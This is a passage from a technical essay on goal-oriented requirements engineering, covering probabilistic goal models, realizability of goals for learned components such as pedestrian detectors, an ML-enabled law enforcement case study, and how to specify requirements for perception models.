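| Case-driven refinement | P(G) = P(Case1) × P(SG1) + P(Case2) × P(SG2) |

Guard introduction multiplies three subgoals in the same way. All these rules assume independence between the subgoals or sub-obstacles.

### The ambulance calculation

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde apply the rules to the ambulance model, with invented statistics:

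1. An ambulance gets lost. 20% of mobilized ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, 10% have no working GPS, and 95% of those with both problems get lost: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019.
2. A mobilized ambulance arrives late. 2% get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Of the lost, stuck and broken-down ambulances, 99%, 98% and 100% miss the 11-minute limit: 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.0429.
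3. The leaf goal, that a mobilized ambulance arrives within 11 minutes, therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.0429 = 0.9571, or about 0.957.
4. Dispatchers reach crews at the station by fax with probability 0.90 and by phone with probability 0.95. Either is enough, so mobilization fails only if both fail: 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995.
5. Crews on the road respond with probability 0.98, and 60% of allocated ambulances are at the station: 0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.989.
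6. An allocated ambulance arrives in time: 0.989 × 0.9571 = 0.947.
7. Dispatchers allocate an ambulance in time with probability 0.98, so the top goal has a probability of 0.98 × 0.947 = 0.928.

The requirement is 0.95, so the severity of violation is 0.022.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde print 0.984 as the result of step 5. This must be a slip, because the sum is 0.989 and only that value leads to their later figures. With 0.984, the top goal would be about 0.923. Their earlier conference paper, *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis* (2012), has the same slip, but its next line gives 0.9466, which requires 0.989.

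Repeating the calculation without some of the obstacles shows what the service should fix:

| Obstacles removed | Top goal |
|---|---|
| None | 92.77% |
| Breakdowns | 93.20% |
| Getting lost | 94.54% |
| Traffic jams | 94.61% |
| Getting lost and traffic jams | 96.44% |
| All three | 96.92% |

Removing any single obstacle still leaves the service short of 95%, while removing any two is enough. A usable limit for one component can be derived only if the service would reach 95% with that component working perfectly. No GPS is reliable enough at present, since even a perfect one yields only 94.54%. Perfect allocation software would not be enough either, because of the 0.947 in step 6. If the service first removes the traffic-jam obstacle, the GPS may fail in at most 7.9% of cases, compared with 10% now.

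### Distributions or probabilities

The two methods can give quite different results for the same system. In the call taking and allocation example, assume that each step takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 60 seconds, and that the two must finish within four minutes in total. Letier and van Lamsweerde's method adds the two times and gives a 90.8% probability of meeting the limit. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's method requires an analyst to first divide the four minutes between the subgoals. If each gets two minutes, each step meets its limit in 86.5% of cases, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 74.8%.

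The product is lower because it counts every overrun as a failure, even when a quick allocation makes up for a slow call. If the refinement is complete in the strict sense, meeting both limits is sufficient for the parent goal, but the goal can still be met when one limit is missed. The milestone rule therefore gives a lower bound for goals with deadlines, so the ambulance service's 0.928 may be too low and the service might meet its standard.

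A single probability also treats an ambulance that arrives a minute late the same as one that arrives three hours late. It covers only one time limit, whereas a distribution of response times gives both the 8-minute and the 14-minute rate. But analysts need far less data to estimate a probability, and they name each obstacle, so they know what to fix. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde describe the older method, which uses distributions, as finer-grained and suited to choosing between designs, and their own as a way to rank obstacles. Both could be useful for a braking system. A probability is enough for the detector, which either reports a pedestrian or doesn't, but the time the car needs to stop requires a distribution.

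### A much weaker completeness condition

To make room for partly satisfied goals, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also relax the strict definition of a complete refinement. They replace entailment with

P(G | SG1, …, SGn, Dom) > 0

This condition is nearly useless for finding missing subgoals, because it requires only that the parent has some chance of holding when all the subgoals hold. A refinement whose parent failed 999,999 times in a million would still count as complete. The train refinement that lacks the subgoal of waiting on the current block would also count, because trains seldom roll back. The braking tree ignores stopping distance but still passes, because the car will sometimes stop in time.

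It is also too weak to support the propagation rules, which Cailliau and van Lamsweerde derive from the strict condition, P(G | SG1, SG2) = 1. Without that condition, the product is no longer a lower bound. If meeting both subgoals achieved the top ambulance goal in only 90% of cases, and nothing else could achieve it, the estimate would fall from 0.928 to 0.835.

Their general rule, from which they derive the simpler ones, does contain the factor P(G | SG1, SG2). An analyst who doubts that a refinement is complete can estimate this factor instead of assuming that it is 1. For the braking tree, it would be the probability that a pedestrian crosses safely when the detector reports them and the controller brakes, given the speeds and distances that occur in traffic. This probability would be hard to estimate, but including it would at least make the model account for stopping distance.

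The definition of an obstacle becomes weaker in the same way, requiring only that the goal has some chance of failing when the obstacle occurs. This change makes sense because 1% of lost ambulances still arrive in time, so the strict definition would not count getting lost as an obstacle. But the weaker definition also counts a full fuel tank as an obstacle, because ambulances with full tanks are sometimes late.

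### Evaluation on a carpooling system

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested their method on the design of a service that matches passengers with drivers who have empty seats. The model has 39 goals and 98 obstacles, 63 of which are leaf obstacles that need an estimate. The service is supposed to get the passenger to the destination for 95% of ride requests, but they calculated that it would do so for 28%.

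This figure is not a forecast for a real service, because the model includes no countermeasures and its probabilities come from the carpooling experience of the two researchers and their colleagues. A low figure is also almost inevitable with so many obstacles. If each of 63 independent problems ruined 2% of rides, only 28% of rides would succeed.

The ranking of obstacles is more useful. When Cailliau and van Lamsweerde considered one leaf obstacle at a time, only six of the 63 were enough to push the service below 95%. The four worst were:

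| Obstacle | Estimated probability | Severity of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver gets lost | 6% | 6.6 points |
| Car is stuck in traffic | 10% | 5.0 points |
| Passenger cancels the request | 3% | 3.7 points |
| Contact information is wrong | 7% | 2.0 points |

Getting lost is less likely than a traffic jam but ranks above it because it can prevent the driver from reaching both the pickup point and the drop-off point. The figures fit a calculation that counts an obstacle once for each goal it obstructs: 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.884, which is 6.6 points below the 0.95 target. This makes sense if a driver has a 6% chance of getting lost on each leg. The same method is harder to justify for cancellations, where the printed severity matches 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.913, because a passenger can cancel a request only once. If 3% of all requests are cancelled, 97% remain, so cancellations alone would not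 breach the target. The ranking is right only if passengers have a 3% chance of cancelling at each of three stages.

A later method, presented in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2015), avoids this double counting. It collects every minimal combination of obstacles that would defeat the top goal, then computes the probability that at least one combination occurs, so an obstacle that threatens several goals counts once. The method needs no refinement patterns and accepts ranges as well as single estimates. However, a parent goal inherits every combination that defeats any of its subgoals, so the calculation ignores backups unless the analyst models them in the obstacle tree. Without that modelling, the method would give 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 instead of 0.995 for the ambulance station, where fax or phone is enough.

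Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, extends the scheme to choosing countermeasures by their effect and cost, and *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020) uses it to compare required with estimated satisfaction for cloud services. The 2015 method got the more realistic test, on an ambulance dispatching system in Brussels, with 71 goals, 76 obstacles and estimates from five experienced paramedics. The model again left out countermeasures, and in it the top goal was certain to miss its 95% target. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde report that this roughly matched what people experience when an intervention has to succeed without any countermeasures. They couldn't publish the real data because it was confidential, so readers can't compare the calculated rate with a measured one.

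## When a goal can be assigned to a learned component

A probability attached to a leaf goal describes how often some agent satisfies it, so the goal first needs an agent that can satisfy it. KAOS has an exact test for whether an agent can. Engineers can complete this test for ordinary software before writing any code, but for a trained model they learn part of the result only after training.

### Realizability

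Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, describe an agent by the variables it monitors and the variables it controls. Any number of agents may monitor a variable, but only one may control it. The agent's behaviour is a rule that takes everything it has monitored and controlled so far and gives the values it may set next. A goal G is realizable by the agent if there is some rule for which

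RUN(agent) = HIST(G)

RUN(agent) is the set of all runs that the rule can produce, and HIST(G) is the set of all histories that the goal allows.

In a mine, for example, a pump controller reads a high-water signal and sets the pump switch. The controller can realize the goal "When the signal is on, turn the switch on", but not "When the water is high, turn the switch on", because it cannot observe the water directly.

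The controller could satisfy the second goal anyway by leaving the switch on forever. This is why the definition requires the two sets to be equal. The goal also allows histories in which the pump is off while the water is low, and a controller that never turns the pump off cannot produce them. The same condition matters for the pedestrian detector, whose goal in the braking tree is to always detect a crossing pedestrian. A program that reported a pedestrian in every frame would satisfy that goal without using the image.

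An agent assigned a goal may behave more strictly than the goal requires, because responsibility means only that the goal allows every run of the agent (RUN(agent) ⊆ HIST(G)).

Analysts can't search through all possible rules, so Letier and van Lamsweerde proved an equivalent that they can check by reading the goal. A goal is unrealizable by an agent exactly when at least one of five conditions holds:

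| Condition | Problem | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The goal depends on something the agent cannot observe | Dispatching software cannot observe where an incident is | Use a record of the location, and make another agent responsible for its accuracy |
| Lack of controllability | The goal constrains something the agent cannot set | The software cannot make an ambulance drive off | Issue an order, and make the crew responsible for following it |
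| Reference to the future | The right action depends on later events | Open the gate at a level crossing if no train will cross in the next few minutes | Act on a present condition that anticipates the event |
| External unachievability | Outside circumstances can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Keep one free in every sector, or exempt such cases |
| Unbounded achievement | The agent can put the goal off forever without ever violating it | An ambulance must "eventually" set off | Add a deadline |

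The third condition also excludes reacting to a value at the instant it occurs. The train-door requirement, "the door state is 'closed' while the measured speed is not zero", therefore fails as written. Referring to the previous speed reading instead fixes this. A pedestrian detector has a longer delay of the same kind, because it must process each image before it can report on it.

### Accuracy goals

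Designers add learned components mostly to cure a lack of monitorability. Letier and van Lamsweerde's main tactic for this problem is to introduce an accuracy goal. Suppose that a goal G mentions a variable m that the agent cannot monitor. The analyst finds an image of it, im, that the agent can monitor, and splits G in two:

- G with im written in place of m
- □(im = m), the accuracy goal

If only some condition on m matters, the accuracy goal can take the weaker form q(im) ⇔ p(m), where p is a condition on the real variable m and q is the matching condition on its image im. Either way, the split separates a fact in the world from the software's representation of it, and makes somebody responsible for keeping the two consistent.

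Patient monitoring shows how the tactics combine. The goal is that a nurse attends any patient whose pulse leaves its safe range. Monitoring software can neither feel the pulse nor move the nurse. The analyst first takes an alarm as a milestone: an unsafe pulse leads to an alarm, and an alarm leads to a nurse. The second subgoal belongs to the nurse. The first still mentions the patient's actual pulse, so the analyst adds a patient record and splits it again:

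1. Every patient has exactly one record.
2. The pulse, safe range and bed number in the record match the patient's.
3. When the pulse in the record is outside the range in the record, the alarm sounds for the bed in the record.

The alarm software is responsible for only the third. If a nurse runs to the wrong bed because somebody moved a patient without updating the record, the software has met its requirement but the accuracy goal has failed. Letier and van Lamsweerde remark that writers on formal specification often neglect accuracy goals, although failures of these goals cause many serious accidents that people blame on poor requirements. They also allow accuracy goals to include tolerances and delays, which any real pulse sensor would need.

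### "A pedestrian is present"

The same tactic applies to the braking system. Start from the goal that the controller brakes whenever a pedestrian is present in the car's path:

PedestrianPresent ⇒ ○ BrakeCommand

The controller cannot monitor PedestrianPresent, so the analyst introduces PedestrianReported as its image:

PedestrianReported ⇔ PedestrianPresent (accuracy goal)

PedestrianReported ⇒ ○ BrakeCommand (requirement on the controller)

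The controller can realize the second line. The first line resembles the goal that Letier and van Lamsweerde assign to an aircraft's wheel sensor, which is to pulse exactly when the wheels turn. They stop refining there because the sensor responds physically to turning wheels. A camera responds to light, whether or not it comes from a pedestrian, so the first line has to be refined further.

In *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* (2018), Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel document the variable of real interest separately from the one that the sensors monitor, and put the assumption that links them into the goal model. Their example is a cruise control that must determine whether a vehicle ahead is in the same lane. No sensor on the car detects lanes. A radar measures the other vehicle's distance, speed and sideways offset, and the software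 predicts the car's own course from data such as its steering angle and wheel speed. From these it estimates the other vehicle's relative position. The design assumes that this position shows whether the vehicle is in the same lane, and that assumption is presumably unreliable where a road starts to bend.

For pedestrians, the accuracy goal breaks into three links:

| Link | Status in KAOS | How it can fail |
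|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in the car's path makes a recognisable difference to the light reaching the camera | Domain hypothesis | Thick fog, or a parked van in the way |
| The pixels match the light | Expectation on the camera | A dirty lens |
| The report is right for the pixels | Requirement on the detector | The model overlooks a child |

The first two links determine whether the image contains the evidence, and the third determines whether the model uses it. If the image lacks the evidence, training can't fix the problem. For example, if a person and a life-size poster of a person produce the same image, no rule for that image can be right in both cases, and the designers need another sensor.

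The third link is unusual. If anyone could write down the condition on pixel values that marks a pedestrian, the detector's requirement would pass the realizability test, because the detector monitors the pixels and controls the report. But realizability requires only that a suitable rule exist, not that anyone know how to find it. Finding the rule was rarely a problem for handwritten software, because a programmer who can read the condition can usually code it. For a learned component, finding the rule is most of the work. In the fog simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues, retraining fixed the detector, so a suitable rule had existed, at least for those scenes, but the first round of training hadn't found it.

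The responsibility rule is also an obstacle to assigning goals to learned components, because every run of the component must be one that the goal allows. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 breaks this rule, just as one that misses half of them does. Analysts can relax the rule by giving the goal a required degree of satisfaction below 1. Whether the detector can take on the goal then depends on its miss rate, which analysts can't know until they have a trained detector to measure. *4D-ARE* (2026), a paper on requirements for agents built from language models, instead objects that goal-oriented methods assume consistent agents, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic. This overstates what KAOS assumes. Letier and van Lamsweerde's agents may have a choice of what to do next, and analysts have always assigned goals to nurses and ambulance crews, who don't always act consistently.

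### A law enforcement project

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, describe a team that had to make such assignments in a system for a UK law enforcement agency. The system helps investigators decide which suspects to look at first in cases of online sexual offending against children. Software engineers, machine-learning developers, psychologists and linguists from several universities have worked on it with the agency since late 2020. They chose KAOS over similar methods for its formal foundations.

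The team interviewed eleven investigators. Security rules allowed only summary notes, from which two researchers independently derived goals. For the first three interviews their agreement was moderate (0.42 to 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It then stayed between 0.62 and 0.86. The number of goals shrank quickly as the team sorted them:

| Stage | Goals |
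|---|---|
| Unique goals from the interviews | 557 |
| Functional goals among them | 499 |
| Environment assumptions among the functional goals | 203 |
| Remaining functional goals | 296 |
| Software requirements within the scope of the prototype | 30 |

The software would thus have to rely on others for about 40% of the functional goals. Some of these duties were new, such as giving feedback to improve the tool's predictions. One investigator was happy to spend time on this, and the team recorded an assumption that investigators would do it.

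Meanwhile, the psychologists and linguists were labelling data. The agency had supplied redacted text from 339 cases, mostly chats, forum posts and private messages. The psychologists marked passages with behavioural codes, each with a definition and instructions for recognising it. Their list grew from 351 codes to 636, and they applied these codes to 88,976 passages. The linguists' list grew from 56 codes to 173, with 110,922 examples. Whenever someone split or merged codes, the team had to go back over text it had already labelled.

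The team connected the two strands by trying to match the concepts in the goals to the labels in the data. Investigators used phrases such as "high harm", which meant different things to different people. The team could often make such a concept more precise by looking at how it appeared in real messages. If a concept had no matching label, the team added a code, asked for more data, or changed the goal.

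After a great deal of manual work, the final mapping used 106 of the 636 behavioural codes and 59 of the 173 linguistic ones. Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that labelling should follow the goals once these have settled. But they don't consider the broad early labelling a mistake, because they learned from it which goals the data could support.

### Who got the 30 requirements

The team assigned 15 of the 30 requirements to learned models, 13 to conventional software and two to investigators. They considered a learned model only if features of the text could approximate the condition in the requirement and labelled examples of that condition existed. They gave conventional software or people the requirements that depended on facts the text didn't reveal, lacked data, or needed high precision for legal reasons. When several models might meet a requirement, the team recorded them as alternatives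 in the goal graph.

In classical KAOS, an agent's interface lists what it can monitor, but Alrajeh and colleagues had to reconstruct each model's interface from its training labels and type of input. They write that monitorability became conditional on whether the text revealed the phenomenon well enough and whether the model could recognise it reliably. The camera raises the same two questions. Realizability depended on the quantity and quality of the labels and on whether the target was learnable at all. They propose adding a notion of "data realizability" to KAOS but leave its formal definition to future work.

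Each learned model reads a passage and returns the probability that a certain feature is present. Its specification gives the form of the input, the mapping from input to probability, and a performance guarantee. The team's example of a guarantee is a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. Recall is the share of passages containing the feature that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged passages that contain it. The team cared more about recall, since overlooking a relevant suspect is worse than following a false lead. But a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so the guarantee also needs a minimum precision.

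For most features the team could choose between two types of model. One was BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune on labelled text. The other was an inductive logic programming (ILP) learner, which looks for explicit logical rules and can manage with few examples. Alrajeh and colleagues report results for three features:

| Feature | Labelled examples | BERT precision | BERT recall | ILP precision | ILP recall |
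|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

They don't state which thresholds applied to which feature. If the example thresholds applied to all three, the team could assign the first feature to BERT and the third to the ILP learner, but the second to neither, because the better recall is only 0.78. After a shortfall like this, the team went back to relabel data, revise the goal, or assign the goal to other software or a person, so all assignments were provisional.

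The thresholds are the weakest part of the account because 0.75 and 0.85 are not connected to a target for the whole system, such as a limit on how many relevant suspects the agency can miss. The perfect recall for the third feature may also be unreliable, since 72 examples leave few for testing.

### The granularity gap

Alrajeh and colleagues found it hard to choose how far to refine a goal, a problem they call the granularity gap. If they refined it into very specific behaviours, each behaviour had too few examples to train a reliable model. If they left it broad, the examples were so varied that models struggled to learn what they had in common, and investigators found the output hard to trust. Merging several narrow codes into a broader one gave the models more examples and improved their performance. Long passages caused a related problem because only part of a passage might show the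 behaviour. Relabelling these passages in smaller units helped.

Letier and van Lamsweerde guarantee that each of their tactics brings a goal strictly closer to one that an agent can realize, so an analyst who keeps refining will eventually reach a realizable goal. This assumption can fail with learned components, because a subgoal can be harder to realize than its parent. "Detect pedestrians" might be feasible with the images a company has, while "detect pedestrians in wheelchairs", as a separate goal with its own model, might not be. The narrower goal may still be worth stating, because a detector that does well on average could perform badly for that group. The analyst can then find the right level of refinement only by going back and forth between the goal graph and the training results.

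People find it difficult to know when to stop refining goals, even without any training results to consider. Batista, Lima and Conte (2024), in *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI*, gave 34 software engineering students a paragraph about an AI-based system and about 100 minutes to model it in KAOS. Some 88% applied the method correctly or with minor errors, but the students said that deciding when to stop was one of the difficulties. Nobody built the system, so the exercise couldn't test whether any of their leaf goals were learnable.

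### What one project can establish

The law enforcement project is a single case, reported by the people who carried it out. One case is still enough to show that analysts cannot always finish assigning goals before anyone looks at the data. It also shows that a team can use KAOS on a sizeable project of this kind and assign every requirement in scope to a named agent.

The study can't show that KAOS made the system better, because no second team tackled the problem without it, and Alrajeh and colleagues don't report whether investigators now find the right suspects more often or sooner. The cases and trained models are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Alrajeh and colleagues warn against assuming that the findings carry over to other agencies, or even to other types of crime. But they expect the links between goals, labels and measured performance to matter in fields such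 as healthcare and finance, which is plausible but untested.

Some of the findings also depend on the tools used. The rule "no labels, no learned model" makes sense for BERT and for rule learners, which need examples of each feature. *4D-ARE* points out that developers configure a language-model agent with a prompt. Given only a written definition, a current language model can look for a feature in a passage, so a rare behaviour would no longer rule out a learned component from the start. The team would still need labelled passages to check whether the model met its thresholds, and labelled passages of a rare behaviour would be just as scarce.

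### Goals with unknown feasibility

If an assignment is provisional, the goal model should record that. Ishikawa and Matsuno (2020), in *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems*, proposed GORE-MLOps, a method that does this. It builds on GRL, a goal notation in which analysts score how much one element contributes to another. According to *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025), each goal starts as "feasibility unknown". Experiments or a first implementation then change this to "feasibility validated" or "feasibility invalidated". The leaves of the graph carry a similar label showing whether experiments have confirmed the contribution scores the analysts first assumed.

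The law enforcement team worked in much this way but did not label the state of each goal. If it had, all 15 of its goals for learned models would have started as unknown, and a goal's state would have changed when its model fell short of its thresholds. Recording the state keeps people from treating a hoped-for assignment as settled, and lets managers see which experiments to run before they commit to a design.

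The results for the third feature show why a single mark per goal is too coarse. With a precision threshold of 0.75, the goal would have been invalidated with the BERT model and validated with the ILP learner, using the same 72 examples. The state therefore belongs to a combination of goal, model and data. "Invalidated" means that no method tried so far has succeeded. This is a much weaker verdict than a lack of monitorability in the older sense, which designers can overcome only by changing what the agent has access to. "Validated" is also provisional, since the experiment covers only the data used in it.

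### Goals for the data

Training a model to find out whether a goal is feasible can be expensive, and some datasets are so poor that the attempt is pointless. Yamani and colleagues therefore build a goal model for the dataset. Its main goals concern quantity, quality, management and ethics, with subgoals such as accuracy, class balance and freedom from discrimination. Analysts weight each goal according to the task and its context, then score the candidate datasets from 0 to 100, with 70 as the minimum acceptable score.

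Some of the inputs can be counted. Classifying data in tables requires at least ten times as many data points as there are classes or features, whichever number is larger. Classifying images requires at least 100 images per class with a pre-trained model and 1,000 without one. These figures come partly from practitioners' rules of thumb, and Yamani and colleagues say that deep learning needs different ones. For other kinds of classification, which would include the text in the law enforcement project, they advise consulting an expert. The overall score also has the usual weakness of weighted scores.

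They tried the model on two past projects. The first aimed to diagnose anaemia from videos of patients' fingertips, sorting people into four classes from healthy to severely anaemic. The researchers had planned to recruit 100 participants, and the plan scored well. They ended up with 80, including few men, few people with fair skin and few people with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after they removed some healthy participants, the ratio of the classes was 3:5:12:40. The collected dataset scored poorly, and the real project had stopped because of low recall and poor accuracy for fair-skinned people.

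The dataset met the minimum size of 40 set by Yamani and colleagues, ten for each of the four classes. But their rule also counts features, and the device recorded three colour averages under each of four lights. If the model used all twelve values, the minimum would have been 120, and even the originally planned dataset would have been too small.

The second project forecast the hourly solar energy reaching the ground in a Saudi city. Strictly speaking, no agent can realize the goal that a forecast matches the future. A model can learn how later values have followed from earlier ones, which helps only if the training period resembles the period to come. The researchers found that two years of data were enough to keep the error below 10%. Two years were not enough for another city, Najran, because several months were missing and the rainfall in those years was unusual there.

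Yamani and colleagues already knew how both projects had turned out when they scored the datasets, so the agreement between scores and outcomes is weak evidence that the model can predict failure. The Najran data met the numerical minimum of two years for a seasonal forecast, but recognizing that the data were unrepresentative required knowledge of the local climate.

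## What a requirement on a learned component can state

Engineers can validate a goal only against a stated requirement. Alrajeh and colleagues used minimum precision and recall as requirements, and many perception software teams do something similar. Some researchers doubt that anyone can properly specify a learned component, which leads to an argument that goal refinement cannot end at one.

### The missing specification

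The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A leaf goal needs a condition that somebody can check the component against, whatever input it receives.
2. The goal of a perception component concerns the world, for example whether a pedestrian is crossing, but the component receives only pixels. Somebody therefore has to translate the condition into one about pixels.
3. Nobody can write the condition about pixels, which is why engineers train a model.
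4. So there is no leaf goal for a perception component.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that the safety standard for road vehicles relies on the first premise. ISO 26262 assumes that developers fully specify each component and verify each refinement against its specification. Using a training set in place of a specification violates this assumption, because a training set is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues also support the third premise. A car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that examples are also needed. If so, engineers could not write the missing condition even with more effort.

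Even the English definition of what a learned component should detect is hard to get right. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot" and suggests that a specification might use "person" instead. The dictionary definition excludes people in wheelchairs, while "person" includes people sitting in cars. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists the lack of a requirements specification as one of the two problems with the greatest impact on conventional models of software quality. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had high-level metrics for safety and comfort, but one called them "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

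### Replies to the argument

A leaf goal can state how often the detector must be right without stating a rule for each image. This reply denies the first premise, and requiring a degree of satisfaction below 1 sets such a rate. However, a rate holds only for a particular mix of images. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in sunny suburbs may miss far more in a city at dusk, and nobody can tell from the rate which pedestrians it will miss. Counting the misses also requires someone to know which images contain pedestrians.

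People can know that, because they are not limited to what the detector receives. They can record where everyone stood, or look at the image and label it. They can then compare the detector's output with the facts without translating anything into pixels, so the second premise is false. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a formal version of this idea, a perception contract, which maps each true state of the world to a set of acceptable outputs. The real component's outputs must stay within that set, and the whole system must stay safe as long as they do. For a car 20 cm left of the lane's centre, a contract might accept any estimate between 10 and 30 cm.

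The drawback of relying on labels is that they become the definition of "pedestrian". *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes training data as an implicit specification that is not mathematically precise. Labels are also inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time. If labellers overlook the same half-hidden child as the detector, the test counts the miss as correct. This check also works only offline, because nobody labels images while the car is driving.

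The third premise is also too strong, because some conditions about pixels don't require a definition of a pedestrian. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions of an image. If the difference doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's. A program can measure the difference from the pixels alone, but somebody has to run experiments with people to find out which differences affect their answers. The condition also covers only changes to an image, so a model can meet it while being wrong about both versions.

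Other partial conditions have similar limits. Salay and colleagues suggest using the fact that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which could remove some false alarms but would not find any missed pedestrians. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) lets engineers write conditions using human concepts, for example that an image showing a head and two legs is never classified as a lorry. But "head" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Mangal and colleagues get its meaning from a second trained model, which links images to words, so the check is only as reliable as that model.

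The argument therefore shows that the leaf at a learned component won't be a complete rule about inputs, but not that refinement has no leaf there. Every form of requirement leaves some behaviour unspecified, and analysts need to know which behaviour that is.

### Averages and subgroups

The simplest requirement sets a minimum for an average, such as recall: "The detector reports at least 99% of the pedestrians in the test images." Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor substitute for recall when pedestrians are rare. If one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian, a program that never reports anyone is 99% accurate.

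An average can hide the cases that matter most. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, tested a detector trained on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The rate was 8% for unobstructed figures between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Small figures are mostly distant, and a car must detect people at a distance to stop comfortably.

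Analysts can instead set a limit for each group and condition: "In daylight, in rain and in fog, the detector reports at least 99% of adults, of children and of wheelchair users." These limits don't protect people whose group nobody listed. They also fail for a group with no images, because analysts can't calculate its miss rate. Gauerhof and colleagues reported that the JAAD dataset lacked people with disabilities, people with different skin colours and people carrying umbrellas.

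The name of a condition can also mislead. The detector missed 39% of the small figures in snow, compared with 47% overall. But the videos showed snow only on the ground, so a detector could meet a requirement for "snow" without being tested in falling snow, which is harder.

### Limits by distance and time

Gauerhof and colleagues derive their own requirements from the car's need to stop if a pedestrian is using the crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must place them within 50 cm of their true position and must not miss them in more than one frame in five. Isolated misses are allowed because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

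The 50 metres come from a miscalculation of the braking distance of a car that travels at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h every second. The car would stop in 25 metres, because it takes three seconds to stop and its average speed is 30 km/h. Fifty metres is how far it would go in three seconds without braking. The mistake is on the safe side, as it leaves 25 metres, or a second and a half, for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake. But pedestrians look smaller from farther away, so an unnecessarily long distance could lead a team to reject a detector that is good enough.

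"One frame in five" also needs a time window. If it allows at most one miss in any five consecutive frames, the detector can't lose a person for more than one frame at a time. But if it allows misses in 20% of the frames in a whole video, the detector could lose a person for two seconds in every ten, and at 60 km/h the car covers 33 metres in two seconds.

This form has the clearest link to safety, but Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't test it properly because most pedestrians in JAAD are close to the car and the team had no software for checking the one-in-five limit over a sequence of frames. The requirement also doesn't cover a person who is hidden behind a van when the car is 50 metres away and steps out when it is 20 metres away.

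### Robustness and human vision

A robustness requirement specifies a change to the image that must not affect the result: "If the detector reports a pedestrian in a clear image, it still reports the pedestrian in the same image with added fog up to a stated density." In symbols, F(g(x)) = F(x), where x is the image, g the change and F the detector. Engineers can generate any number of such tests without labelling the new images. They have to list the changes explicitly because, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out, there is no agreed definition of robustness. The tests do not cover changes missing from the list or pedestrians that the detector misses even in the clear image.

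Engineers also have to decide how much fog is fair. Hu and colleagues answered this kind of question by experiment, for the task of recognising cars:

1. They gave each changed image a score for visual change. The score is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image degrades.
2. About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. The changes were of eight kinds, including frost, blur and brightness.
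3. For each kind, Hu and colleagues looked for the amount of change at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, the limit was a score of 0.84.
4. They required a model's accuracy on images changed within this limit to be at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement, which needs no labels, compares the model's answers before and after the change.

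None of the 13 image classifiers tested, all from 2022 or earlier, met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of each classifier's accuracy loss is more useful than this result, because the test was stricter for models than for people. The limit for people was set where their decline in accuracy became statistically significant, whereas a model passed only if the data showed that its accuracy had not declined. A model whose accuracy didn't change at all would fail such a test about 95% of the time. The classifiers trained on detailed photographs lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. The worst classifier for low-resolution images lost eight points when the contrast changed, which is a real weakness.

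Requirements of this kind are not enough on their own. In one illustration by Hu and colleagues, a model meets the accuracy requirement even though it recognises only one car in three, because it does so both before and after a change in brightness. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would meet the second requirement perfectly, because its answer would never change. The standard also sets no requirement for conditions where people see badly, such as an unlit road, even though a car could carry sensors that work in the dark. The limits are also specific to a task and a type of image, so a pedestrian detector would need its own experiment. The limit of 0.61 for frost, for example, was for low-resolution images.

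### Refusal outside the intended domain

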